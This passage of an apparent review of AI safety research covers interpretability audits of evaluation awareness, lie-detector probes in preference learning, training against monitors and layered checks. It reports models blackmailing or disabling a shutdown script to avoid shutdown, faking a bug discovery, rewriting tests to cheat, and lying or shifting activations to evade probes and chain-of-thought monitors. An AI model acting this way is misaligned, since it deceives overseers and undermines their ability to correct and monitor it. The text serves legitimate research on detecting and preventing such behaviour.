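The most effective direction restored around three quarters of the gap between the two models on the honeypots, but only a small part of it on research sabotage. Leike's view that awareness explains little of Anthropic's progress fits the research sabotage result much better than the honeypot result. The results may differ partly because the honeypots closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Training on those scenarios could have taught the model both to behave well and to recognise this kind of test.

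The 8–9% figure is uncertain. It is the highest of 14 results, so luck probably inflated it. The researchers set the steering strength by trial and error, and they matched the random features in strength to the ten autoencoder features but not to the four directions from prompt pairs. They also could not rule out that some directions mixed awareness with something closer to ethics. In the deletion example, the steered model did not reason about the deletion, which is unusual and may mean that steering impaired its reasoning. But steering may have removed only part of the awareness, in which case the true effect is larger.

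The researchers also examined the model's behaviour without steering. They took 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the rest, four of the awareness features were slightly better than chance at predicting which answers would be misaligned. The features seem to have some effect even without steering, but they explain little of the variation between answers.

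Anthropic's evidence does not support the more dramatic account in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which says that the tests had been measuring awareness instead of alignment and that the model had deliberately chosen the most ethical action to pass. Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4 with or without steering, and the researchers found no features suggesting an intent to deceive. When steering did cause misbehaviour, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its principles. This would still be a problem for evaluators, because the reminder would be missing in real use.

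The audit is the strongest evidence so far that applied interpretability is useful. A sparse autoencoder helped the researchers notice the problem, and steering let them estimate its size, which Apollo could not do from outputs alone. But Anthropic says it does not yet understand how the model recognises a test, so the result gives little support to the idea that safety depends on reverse engineering models.

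### The follow-up with Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic used the finding when it trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that his team identified and removed a dataset that caused a lot of evaluation awareness. He describes the resulting model as much less aware of tests and much better aligned.

Anthropic is more cautious in the system card for Opus 4.5. It says it removed several kinds of training material that it suspected of making the model mention tests, but that this was only partly effective. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 never trained on anything resembling a honeypot. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training and ended at about Sonnet 4.5's level.

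The influence of awareness on behaviour did seem to fall. When researchers repeated the steering experiments, the model mentioned tests less, but misbehaviour rose only slightly and only in a few settings. In the automated audits, subtracting random features had a similar though weaker effect, so some of that small rise probably came from the disturbance itself. Leike's description fits the system card if he meant that awareness mattered less, but is harder to reconcile with it if he meant that the model noticed tests less. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the experiments used somewhat different directions and tests from the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

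Anthropic thinks part of the model's remaining awareness of being tested came from training it to consider why a user might be making a request. One possible reason for a strange request is that it is a test. If so, developers cannot easily remove all of this awareness, because the same habit helps a model notice when a user intends harm.

The problem has also returned with Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the model mentions tests significantly more often than its earlier models, and that its internal representations can largely separate tests from real use. So far the effects on behaviour appear modest. Steering against awareness of being tested has become a fairly regular part of pre-release testing, and Anthropic added a section to a later system card on estimating the awareness that a model does not express.

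### Does the model believe what it says?

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues gave up on measuring InstructGPT's honesty because they could not determine what the model believed. Researchers still can't observe a model's beliefs directly, but they can sometimes tell that it represents a situation internally in a way that differs from its description.

The Opus 4.5 system card describes a case in which an auditing model, playing a search engine, returned invented news stories saying that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team during a scandal. An early version of Opus 4.5, which knew that the user could not see the search results, told the user that interpretability research was making interesting progress. From the transcript alone, Opus 4.5 seems to have been covering up for Anthropic.

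Sparse autoencoder features suggested a less alarming explanation. A feature associated with prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads, was active on the fake stories. A feature for ignoring prompt injections became active just before the model answered. Anthropic had trained the model to disregard suspicious text, and the model had apparently done so here. But a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active, so the model seems to have represented its silence as a kind of concealment. The researchers found the same pattern in a sample of ordinary training transcripts, including one where the model ignored a hidden instruction to write in capital letters. This gave Anthropic a specific part of its training to reconsider.

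Feature labels can also mislead. The researchers associated another feature with fraud and deception, but found it active when users asked the model to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic could not tell whether the model had classified the role-play as deceptive or was only checking whether it was. A monitor built on this feature would raise many false alarms.

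### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic presented a different way of reading a model's unspoken assessments. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, asks what a model would become more likely to say if its activations at some layer changed slightly. For each layer, they calculated

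J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t).

Here h(t) stands for the activations at position t in a text, and h_final(t′) for those in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much the second changes when the first changes a little. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts, because in any single prompt a concept may affect the next words for reasons peculiar to that prompt. They could then translate any activations h into a ranked list of words:

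readout = softmax( W · norm(Jh) ).

W is the model's own matrix for turning its final activations into a score for each word. Norm rescales the activations first, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W directly. It therefore assumes that a concept is represented the same way in every layer, and it tends to produce gibberish in the earlier layers.

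When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for instance, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the readout, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such contents to the thoughts a person can describe, as opposed to the brain activity that controls breathing. The comparison with consciousness is controversial, but the readout's uses in auditing don't depend on it.

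Gurnee and colleagues returned to the scenario in which an executive plans to shut a model down and is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the readout included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the planned shutdown. But "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on, so the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 of 180 runs, or about 7%.

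This result agrees well with the 2025 audit and comes from a different method, although the model and the company are the same. It also supports the milder interpretation, because the model still refused in the large majority of runs, typically with the argument that blackmail is wrong whatever happens to the model.

Another case bears more directly on honesty. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a bug in an operating system's code. It failed, and decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" on the verb "add", before the model's own text hinted at deception. These words would presumably not have appeared if the model had made an honest mistake.

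The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment. Routine processing can bypass the representations it reads, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass them too. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whom Anthropic invited to comment, note that these representations account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer.

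A third commentator, Neel Nanda, leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he reports that he reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming and would like to use the lens in audits of Google's Gemini models. But he expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He says almost no existing interpretability technique could reliably flag everything important. He sees the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses for auditors to test in other ways.

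Nanda also thinks errors in the lens matter more when researchers remove a concept than when they read it. An imperfect direction removes only part of the concept and also disturbs something else, which is a reason to treat the 7% blackmail rate as a rough estimate.

### Finding a planted objective

When researchers audit a real model, nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other researchers to find it. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model had learned that reward models share certain biases, such as a bias towards recipes that contain chocolate. It had also learned to satisfy those biases in its answers and to hide this from users.

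Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its internals and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried prompts meant to expose the objective. The game is good evidence that auditors need more than outputs, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of the teams' skill.

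Gurnee and colleagues later tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the question was a simple multiplication. Neither word appeared for an otherwise similar model without the hidden objective, or when the researchers applied the logit lens to the model that had it. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from a list dominated by words such as "assistant" and "chat".

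They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. It was trained in three stages: on artificial documents describing ways to cheat, then on programming tasks, and finally with safety training that only partly corrected it. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the readout at all three stages, but hardly ever in a comparison model that had gone through none of them.

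The signal was already strong after the first stage, before practice had rewarded any cheating, so the lens may have been detecting the vocabulary of the documents as much as a disposition to cheat. Practice strengthened the signal, which suggests the lens was detecting some of both. A bad habit a model learned purely from rewards, with no text describing it, might produce a weaker signal. Planted objectives are useful for comparing tools, but they may make detection look easier than it will be with real ones.

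### Where sparse autoencoders fell short

Much of the hope for reverse engineering rested on sparse autoencoders. If every feature had a clear meaning and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations with negligible error, researchers could describe what a model represents at each layer, then work out how the features in one layer produce those in the next. Doing this for every layer would reveal the network's algorithm.

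Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on the approach. Like others in the field, the team judged new autoencoders by how little error they left for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team later concluded that it had learned little from them. Although an error of zero would be valuable, nobody could say how useful a smaller error was, or how small it had to be before people could trust the features.

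The team learned more when it gave autoencoders a job to do. One test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary probe uses all the activations. The alternative was a sparse probe, which uses only the strengths fᵢ of a small set S of autoencoder features:

score = b + Σ wᵢfᵢ, for i in S.

The team expected the sparse probe to perform better on requests unlike those in its training data. An ordinary probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, such as harmful requests happening to be shorter. A probe restricted to meaningful features should be less prone to this. Google DeepMind reports that the prediction was largely wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model.

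One possible explanation is reconstruction error. A sparse probe cannot use information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and some of that information may be what carries over to new situations. Another possibility is that features that are easy to name don't match the distinctions the model makes. The result is consistent with both explanations, and either would be a reason not to treat autoencoder features as a complete list of a model's concepts.

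Ordinary probes performed well in the comparison, and Anthropic already uses one as the first stage of its Constitutional Classifiers. That probe works because Anthropic knew what it wanted to detect and could produce plenty of labelled examples. But an evaluator looking for a new kind of deception has no such examples.

Sparse autoencoders are more useful in that second situation. Google DeepMind still considers them powerful for discovering things that researchers weren't looking for, and the growth of the fakery features in Sonnet 4.5 is a good example. Once researchers have a clear target, the team thinks they do better to build a dataset for it. The team points out that the best steering direction in the Sonnet 4.5 audit came from a single pair of prompts, despite years of work on autoencoders. That is true for the honeypots, but in the longer automated audits, the autoencoder feature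 for fake or suspicious content was one of the two directions that most clearly increased several kinds of misbehaviour.

The team gave autoencoders lower priority because it judged that they were not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. This is one of the few times a leading alignment group has said publicly that a popular line of work was getting too many resources.

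### Google DeepMind's change of course

Nanda's team has also given up the broader goal of near-complete reverse engineering, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The error that autoencoders leave shows no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one component of a network to see what it does, others may compensate, making the disabled one look less important than it is. The behaviour that most worries safety researchers now unfolds over long stretches of written reasoning and many uses of software tools, and a full account of how a model picks its next word would explain only a small part of it.

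The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and looks for a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models where success should indicate progress towards the goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, the task might be to take a current model that is clearly aware of being tested and suppress that awareness. Researchers should choose a task only if success would change their minds about whether they are getting closer to the goal.

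The team acknowledges that a method can do well on a proxy task without serving the goal behind it. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would score very well on some benchmarks but miss any model that lies without saying so. Researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will have the same problem as a policy that optimises too hard for a reward model. The team recommends that researchers try to disprove their own results and replace a proxy task when better scores no longer reflect progress towards the goal.

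Its other main recommendation is to try simple methods first, including ones that don't involve examining the model's internals. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown, which looks a lot like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let itself be shut down. When they rewrote the instructions to give shutdown priority over everything else, the model always complied.

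In this case, an evaluator could find the cause of the behaviour without interpretability tools. The approach depends on the model's written reasoning being a reasonably accurate account of why it acts, which researchers can't assume. But it did let them make a prediction and test it, which a plausible feature label alone does not.

### The dispute over what to do next

Some critics think the change came years late. Dan Hendrycks responded that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that his doubts about interpretability were why he had left it out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper on which he was lead author. He blamed the field's culture, saying that admiration for a few people had kept one approach dominant for too long. His essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that large networks are complex systems, like weather or an ant colony, and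 that nobody should expect to reduce them to small mechanisms a person can follow. He prefers to work from the top down, starting with how a whole network represents a concept such as honesty.

This objection is strong against reverse engineering but weak against most of what has worked. Steering against awareness in Sonnet 4.5 was already quite close to the top-down work that Hendrycks recommends. Nanda distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that find its algorithms. Probes, steering directions, autoencoder features and the Jacobian lens all find variables, as do nearly all the successes described above. An evaluator can learn that a model represents a scenario as fake without knowing how it reached that conclusion. Techniques that find algorithms have not yet had comparable success in a safety audit.

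Other critics objected to the team's new standard, which asks every project for a measurable benefit within ten years. One argued that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them. This critic expected the standard to steer talented people away from the work most likely to explain how intelligence works, and saw it as part of a wider retreat in which much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment and settles for small reductions in risk.

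Defenders replied that small steps account for the vast majority of progress, and that not everyone agrees a deep theory of intelligence is necessary for survival. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected science may produce the rarest and largest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. Its argument is about what the next researcher to join the field should work on. Many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work most, so the team expects that too many already choose it. The team also puts considerable weight on artificial general intelligence arriving within two to five years, which would make slow research less valuable. Someone who expects it to take several decades could accept the rest of the argument and still want more basic science.

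Neither side has much data, but the way the best results came about doesn't fit neatly with the team's advice. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit, told the team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. His group picks a puzzling behaviour and tries one tool after another until it understands it. The Jacobian lens came about in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues set out to learn which representations a model can put into words, and were surprised to find that the model used the same representations for much of its silent reasoning. They had a useful auditing tool only after answering that question. Google DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually good at exploring this way and doubts that most researchers could do the same.

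## Do the three fields make one another work better?

Google DeepMind's team was advising whoever joined interpretability next, but a laboratory also has to decide whether that person should join interpretability at all. That depends partly on how much progress in interpretability would help with oversight and robustness. Economists call two things substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. A laboratory could put its effort wherever progress was easiest if the three fields were substitutes, but if they were complements, the weakest field would limit progress in the other two.

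Progress in one field can make progress in another more valuable or less valuable. Suppose a lie detector catches 80% of a model's lies, but loses half of that ability once training puts pressure on it, so it catches only 40%. Interpretability research that raised the 80% to 90% would then add 5 points. If robustness research had already made the detector keep all of its ability, the same improvement would add 10 points, so the two are complements. Separate checks on the same answers are more like substitutes. A second check that catches half of the lies the first one misses adds 10 points if the first misses 20%, but only 1 point if the first misses 2%.

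Sometimes a simple method can replace an interpretability tool. When Anthropic compared ways of detecting lies, asking a model whether its own statements were truthful achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truthful statement, so guessing scores 0.5.) Using a version of the model fine-tuned for honesty raised this to 0.88, and probes for truth did worse than these simple techniques. In other cases, examining a model's internals provides information that its answers can't, as when Anthropic estimated how much awareness of being tested had inflated Claude Sonnet 4.5's results.

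### Lie detectors in preference learning

FAR.AI has studied what happens when an interpretability tool helps produce the training signal. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The method works as follows:

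1. Experts label 5% of the examples, and researchers use them to train a probe on the model's activations.
2. The probe checks the answers in the remaining examples. Experts judge the answers it flags, and cheaper labellers judge the rest.
3. The developer trains the model on the resulting preferences.

Cundy and Gleave simulated both groups of labellers with a fixed rule that scored an undetected lie 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The probability of preferring one answer to another was σ(difference in scores), where σ is the logistic function used in training reward models. The labels therefore favoured an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie over the truth about 12% of the time. A model could still do best by telling lies that the probe missed.

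They compared DPO, which learns from the fixed pairs of answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from a reward model's scores. The table's third column is calculated from the labelling rule.

| Training method | Lies the probe caught | Comparisons in which the labels favoured the lie | Lies among the trained model's answers |
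|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

The middle row is the most informative because most of the labels favoured the truth, yet the model lied almost every time. Reinforcement learning let it try many answers and find the kinds of lie that scored well. DPO didn't allow this, and the model's rate of lying stayed much closer to the share of labels that favoured lies.

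The probe's threshold also mattered. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, the probe caught about 68% of lies. With a weak KL penalty, about 90% of answers were then undetected lies, while a strong penalty brought lying down towards zero. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1%, the probe caught about 91% of lies, and the penalty made much less difference. A developer trying to save money on expert labels would be tempted to choose the dangerous 0.1% setting. Cundy and Gleave doubt that leading developers can rely on a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models uses ever weaker ones.

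The probe was still of some use against the deceptive model. Most of the model's lies scored just below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught those lies, though with more false alarms.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the reinforcement-learning experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They adjusted the KL penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its starting point during training. With a probe that caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. They counted a lie as undetected unless the probe gave it a score of at least 99.9%, so the more sensitive setting used for labelling might have caught some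 of these lies.

The trend could have gone the other way, because larger reward models learn the labellers' preferences more accurately, including the preference for undetected lies. When the probes were less sensitive, larger reward models did favour such lies more strongly than smaller ones. Larger models seem to have made up for this by being more honest before reinforcement learning began. The result is therefore more reassuring about models that start out fairly honest than about those that don't, and undetected lies in one answer out of seven is still a high rate.

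The cheap labellers usually preferred a lie if nobody had flagged it, which made the set-up harsh in one way. But it was easy in other ways, because every comparison put a truthful answer against a deceptive one, which real preference data seldom does, and every lie could be detected from information in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues also did not test reasoning models.

### Detectors on unfamiliar data

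Anthropic considers activations promising to monitor because they correspond to the model's reasoning and are hard for the model to control. But it warns that a monitor trained on artificial examples may fail on a model's own outputs. Hollinsworth and colleagues found this problem in their lie detectors. When they trained a detector on answers written by other models, then applied it to answers written by the 8-billion-parameter model whose activations it read, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers at its most sensitive settings.

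With probes trained on MASK, a separate test of honesty, undetected lies were about as rare as with probes trained on the original data. But on Qwen models, the MASK-trained probes wrongly flagged over 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. If 100 of 1,000 answers were lies, such a probe would send the experts 90 lies and more than 270 truthful answers, so over three quarters of the answers they reviewed would be false alarms.

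A simpler version of the method needs no experts once the probe is trained and gives every flagged answer a low score. Surprisingly, it worked about as well, even when the MASK-trained probe wrongly flagged up to half of truthful answers. But it also gives many truthful answers low scores, and the study did not measure the effect on the model's wider abilities.

Making a probe more accurate on a fixed test may therefore do little for oversight unless somebody also works on how it behaves outside that test. The easiest remedy is probably better training data, which might come from a team that works on neither interpretability nor robustness.

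### Training against an internal monitor

FAR.AI used its probe only to label data. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, put monitors directly into reinforcement learning. A small model, Qwen3-4B, earned rewards for solving programming problems, but could cheat by rewriting the function that tested its code. The monitor was a probe in some experiments and a larger language model in others. Flagged answers lost reward, but the model still ended up cheating in most runs.

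The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they would work. For comparison, the researchers made artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts and reversing a random 10% or 30% of them. These did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% accurate version, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. The model could not learn to exploit random errors the way it could exploit a real monitor's patterned ones.

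With the probe, the model first cheated in ways that it already missed. Later, once cheating was common, the model's activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores. This shift is more worrying than the earlier cheating because other interpretability tools also rely on those activations. Using a probe trained on examples of this particular kind of cheating suppressed it, but the activations still shifted in new runs. A developer could therefore see good behaviour and not realise that the probe had become less reliable.

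Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but put more pressure on the monitor. With the heaviest penalty, set in proportion to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Removing flagged answers from the training data, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations but did not stop the model from cheating in ways that the probe had always missed.

Another option is to keep updating the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probe scores as the only signal for changing behaviour, along with a penalty for drifting from the original model. For a probe with score z = w·h + b, where a positive score indicates dishonesty, the training loss at each word or word fragment was

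max(0, 1 + z).

The loss is zero only if the score is −1 or lower, so the activations have to be clearly on the honest side. In a similar experiment with probes for harmfulness, the loss fell to zero when the probes were left unchanged, but the models kept complying with harmful requests.

Refitting the probes after each update changed the models' behaviour. On MASK, the honesty score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one simple probe and to 0.75 with a group of them, with no loss of general ability. New probes trained afterwards still detected dishonesty almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99.

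This is the best evidence that training on a model's internals need not stop auditors from using them to detect problems. However, the researchers refitted the probes on the same labelled texts each time. Refitting shows where known examples of dishonesty now lie in the activations, but it might not reveal a new kind of dishonesty. A probe's score also doesn't indicate what a good answer would look like. Models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused outright. One responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were garbled.

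*Features as Rewards* (2026) ran the probe on a frozen copy of the network, so the model in training could affect the score only through the text it wrote, not by shifting its activations. The model learned the intended behaviour instead of evading the probe, although more training might change that. How the score is used in training may also matter. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that preference training with a probe kept toxicity more detectable than preference training with an ordinary classifier, but that supervised fine-tuning with a probe had no such advantage.

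Zvi Mowshowitz has called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique", because it may teach models to defeat the tools that auditors depend on. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of cheating in programming tasks, argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to research how to train on these signals. The results so far favour Nanda's position, since the outcome depends on choices that researchers can study. They don't yet show that a developer could safely train a leading model this way, because most come from fairly small models and relatively short training.

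### Written reasoning

If training makes a probe unreliable, researchers may be able to fit another to the same activations. They can't replace a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, in the same way. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalising a model's suspicious reasoning led it to disguise that reasoning. They also cite a later study suggesting that grading only the final output can make reasoning less revealing too.

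The more a signal reveals about misconduct, the more a developer gains by training on it, and the more the developer loses if training makes the signal uninformative. Training on the signal is one way to correct the misconduct, but the developer may then be unable to tell whether the correction worked.

OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. This rule is easy to break by accident, and OpenAI has found that graders scored the reasoning in some training runs for recent models. Its analysis made it less concerned about those incidents, but it still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it harder to monitor. In an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI also reported, in a safety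 card quoted by Gizmodo, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

As a compromise, Cundy and Gleave recommend training with one monitor and holding others back to check whether the model has adapted to the first. This works only if what the model learns about evading one monitor doesn't help it evade the others. Wong and colleagues tested this with models they had trained against one AI judge. That judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. The held-back judges were better than nothing, but they had lost much of their value.

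### AI help with interpretability

Oversight can also make interpretability more productive. A sparse autoencoder may yield 100,000 features, each of which needs a name. At five minutes per feature, naming them would take one person more than four years of full-time work. If an AI model proposes the names, as one did for part of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, people can concentrate on the few features that seem important.

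They can also test the proposed names. If a feature represents legal language, it should be active on legal texts that the AI has not seen and mostly inactive on everything else. Naming features is easier to delegate than much other research because a wrong name leads to wrong predictions.

Wong and colleagues divided the work in a similar way to study how their AI judge failed, but they examined the model's answers, not its activations. A language model compared cheating answers with others and listed features that might explain the judge's mistakes. The researchers merged duplicate features, scored answers from the training runs for each one and checked which were associated with wrong verdicts. Explanations placed after the code appeared in 5% of cheating answers when the model trained without the judge and in 29% when it trained against the judge. The share that printed labelled test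 results rose from 5% to 21%.

This helped identify what misled the judge, but each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes. Of the features the paper highlights, the one with the strongest correlation was the proportion of comments in the code, a feature the researchers had added themselves after looking at some answers. The AI saved a lot of reading, but people who knew what to look for were still needed.

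An AI's explanation of another model is itself an output that people may struggle to check, and closely related models may share blind spots. As these explanations become easier to produce, good methods of checking them become more valuable, and oversight research aims to develop those methods.

### Layered checks

A developer can use a judge, a probe and a monitor of written reasoning together, so that a bad case gets through only if all of them miss it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes such a system, with classifiers that read activations working alongside automated investigators. How much the combination helps depends on whether the checks tend to miss the same cases.

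Suppose three checks each miss 20% of bad cases. If their failures are independent, all three miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Now suppose that a common cause, such as an unfamiliar kind of task, defeats all three in 10% of bad cases. For each check still to miss 20% overall, it must miss one ninth of the other 90%. The share that gets past all three is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

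or about 10.1%. Each check is exactly as accurate as before, but more than twelve times as many bad cases get through. The next table shows what several improvements would achieve.

| Change to the three checks | Bad cases that get past every check |
|---|---|
| None | 10.12% |
| Add a fourth check with the same weakness | 10.01% |
| Halve the errors that don't come from the common cause | 10.02% |
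| Halve how often the common cause occurs | 5.13% |
| Add a check that misses half of all bad cases, independently of the others | 5.06% |

The last of these checks misses half of everything, yet it does far more good than a fourth check that misses only 20%. Funding based on accuracy alone would go to the wrong check. If the original checks all failed independently, the last check would reduce the total only from 0.8% to 0.4%, about a twelfth of the reduction it makes when they share a weakness.

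This is a reason to spend some money outside the field that currently produces the most accurate checks, but only on checks that fail for different reasons. The four AI judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment look like one kind of check, since tricks learned against one also worked on the other three. A probe reads activations, so it seems more different, but it may have learned a judge's mistakes if researchers trained it on that judge's verdicts. Developers can test for this by planting 1,000 known bad cases and counting how many both checks in a pair miss. In the example, two independent checks would both miss about 40, while two checks with the shared weakness would both miss about 111.

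The count would also need repeating, because the 10% could change. Anthropic warns that a monitor's failures may be concentrated in the episodes where a model behaves maliciously. Training could have the same effect even if the model isn't malicious. If a developer penalises every bad case the checks catch, the model will produce fewer of those, and a growing share of the remaining cases will be ones that all three checks miss.

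## What do counts of papers show about where the effort goes?

A developer deciding whether to fund a different kind of check needs to know where its effort already goes, but outsiders can mostly only guess. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it was underinvested in robustness and interpretability but gave no figures. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a breakdown of staff, computing or money by field. People who want to compare the fields therefore count papers, which are public, but their results depend heavily on which papers they include and how they group them.

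### The field before OpenAI's admission

Six months before OpenAI's post, robustness looked like the largest of the three fields. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's map of the scientific literature, which groups papers that cite one another. They looked for groups with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. In reward learning, which includes RLHF, a system learns its objective from people instead of having a programmer write it down.

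Of the 15,197 papers found, 6,154 were in the robustness groups, 5,004 in the interpretability groups and 4,039 in reward learning. Reward learning, the field closest to OpenAI's own programme, was the smallest by this count.

But 4,406 of the robustness papers fell into a single group, almost exclusively about adversarial examples. Probably few of them would have helped a developer protect a reward model, the gap that worried FAR.AI's researchers a year later.

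### Papers by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The corrected version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that the three companies published from January 2022 to July 2024.

| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
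| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Five smaller categories | 11 | 14% |

These figures are no longer current, as they predate Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, its auditing tool Petri and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But in the two years after OpenAI's admission, there were about three papers on feedback for each one on robustness, which seems to support what OpenAI said about robustness. The figures give less support to the idea that companies neglected interpretability, which accounted for nearly a quarter of the papers.

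Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers. In the study's first version, which covered only 61 papers, it had produced 12 of the 17 on interpretability, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had produced the other five. The correction raised the interpretability total to 19, so Anthropic's share was probably still above 60%. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history. An average over the three companies can therefore be high even when two of them do little work on a topic.

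The counts also depend on how papers were selected and categorized. To be included, a paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who listed the company as an affiliation. It also had to be relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from accidents or misuse. Delaney and colleagues went through the websites by hand and searched a preprint server for titles containing safety-related terms. They then read titles and abstracts, assigned each paper to the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

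Each paper gets only one category, so someone has to decide where to put papers that fit more than one. The language model labelled an OpenAI paper on prover-verifier games as interpretability, and Delaney and colleagues moved it to human feedback. These games train a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. A study of over-optimisation could reasonably count as work on feedback or on robustness. If five of the 31 feedback papers were such studies and were counted under robustness instead, the ratio of feedback to robustness papers would fall from 3.1 to 1.7.

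The feedback category also covers a wide range of work, from RLHF, which companies already use in their products, to debate and iterated distillation and amplification, which are mostly still research ideas. The 39% therefore doesn't separate work on scalable oversight from work on making chatbots more helpful.

### Objections to the company count

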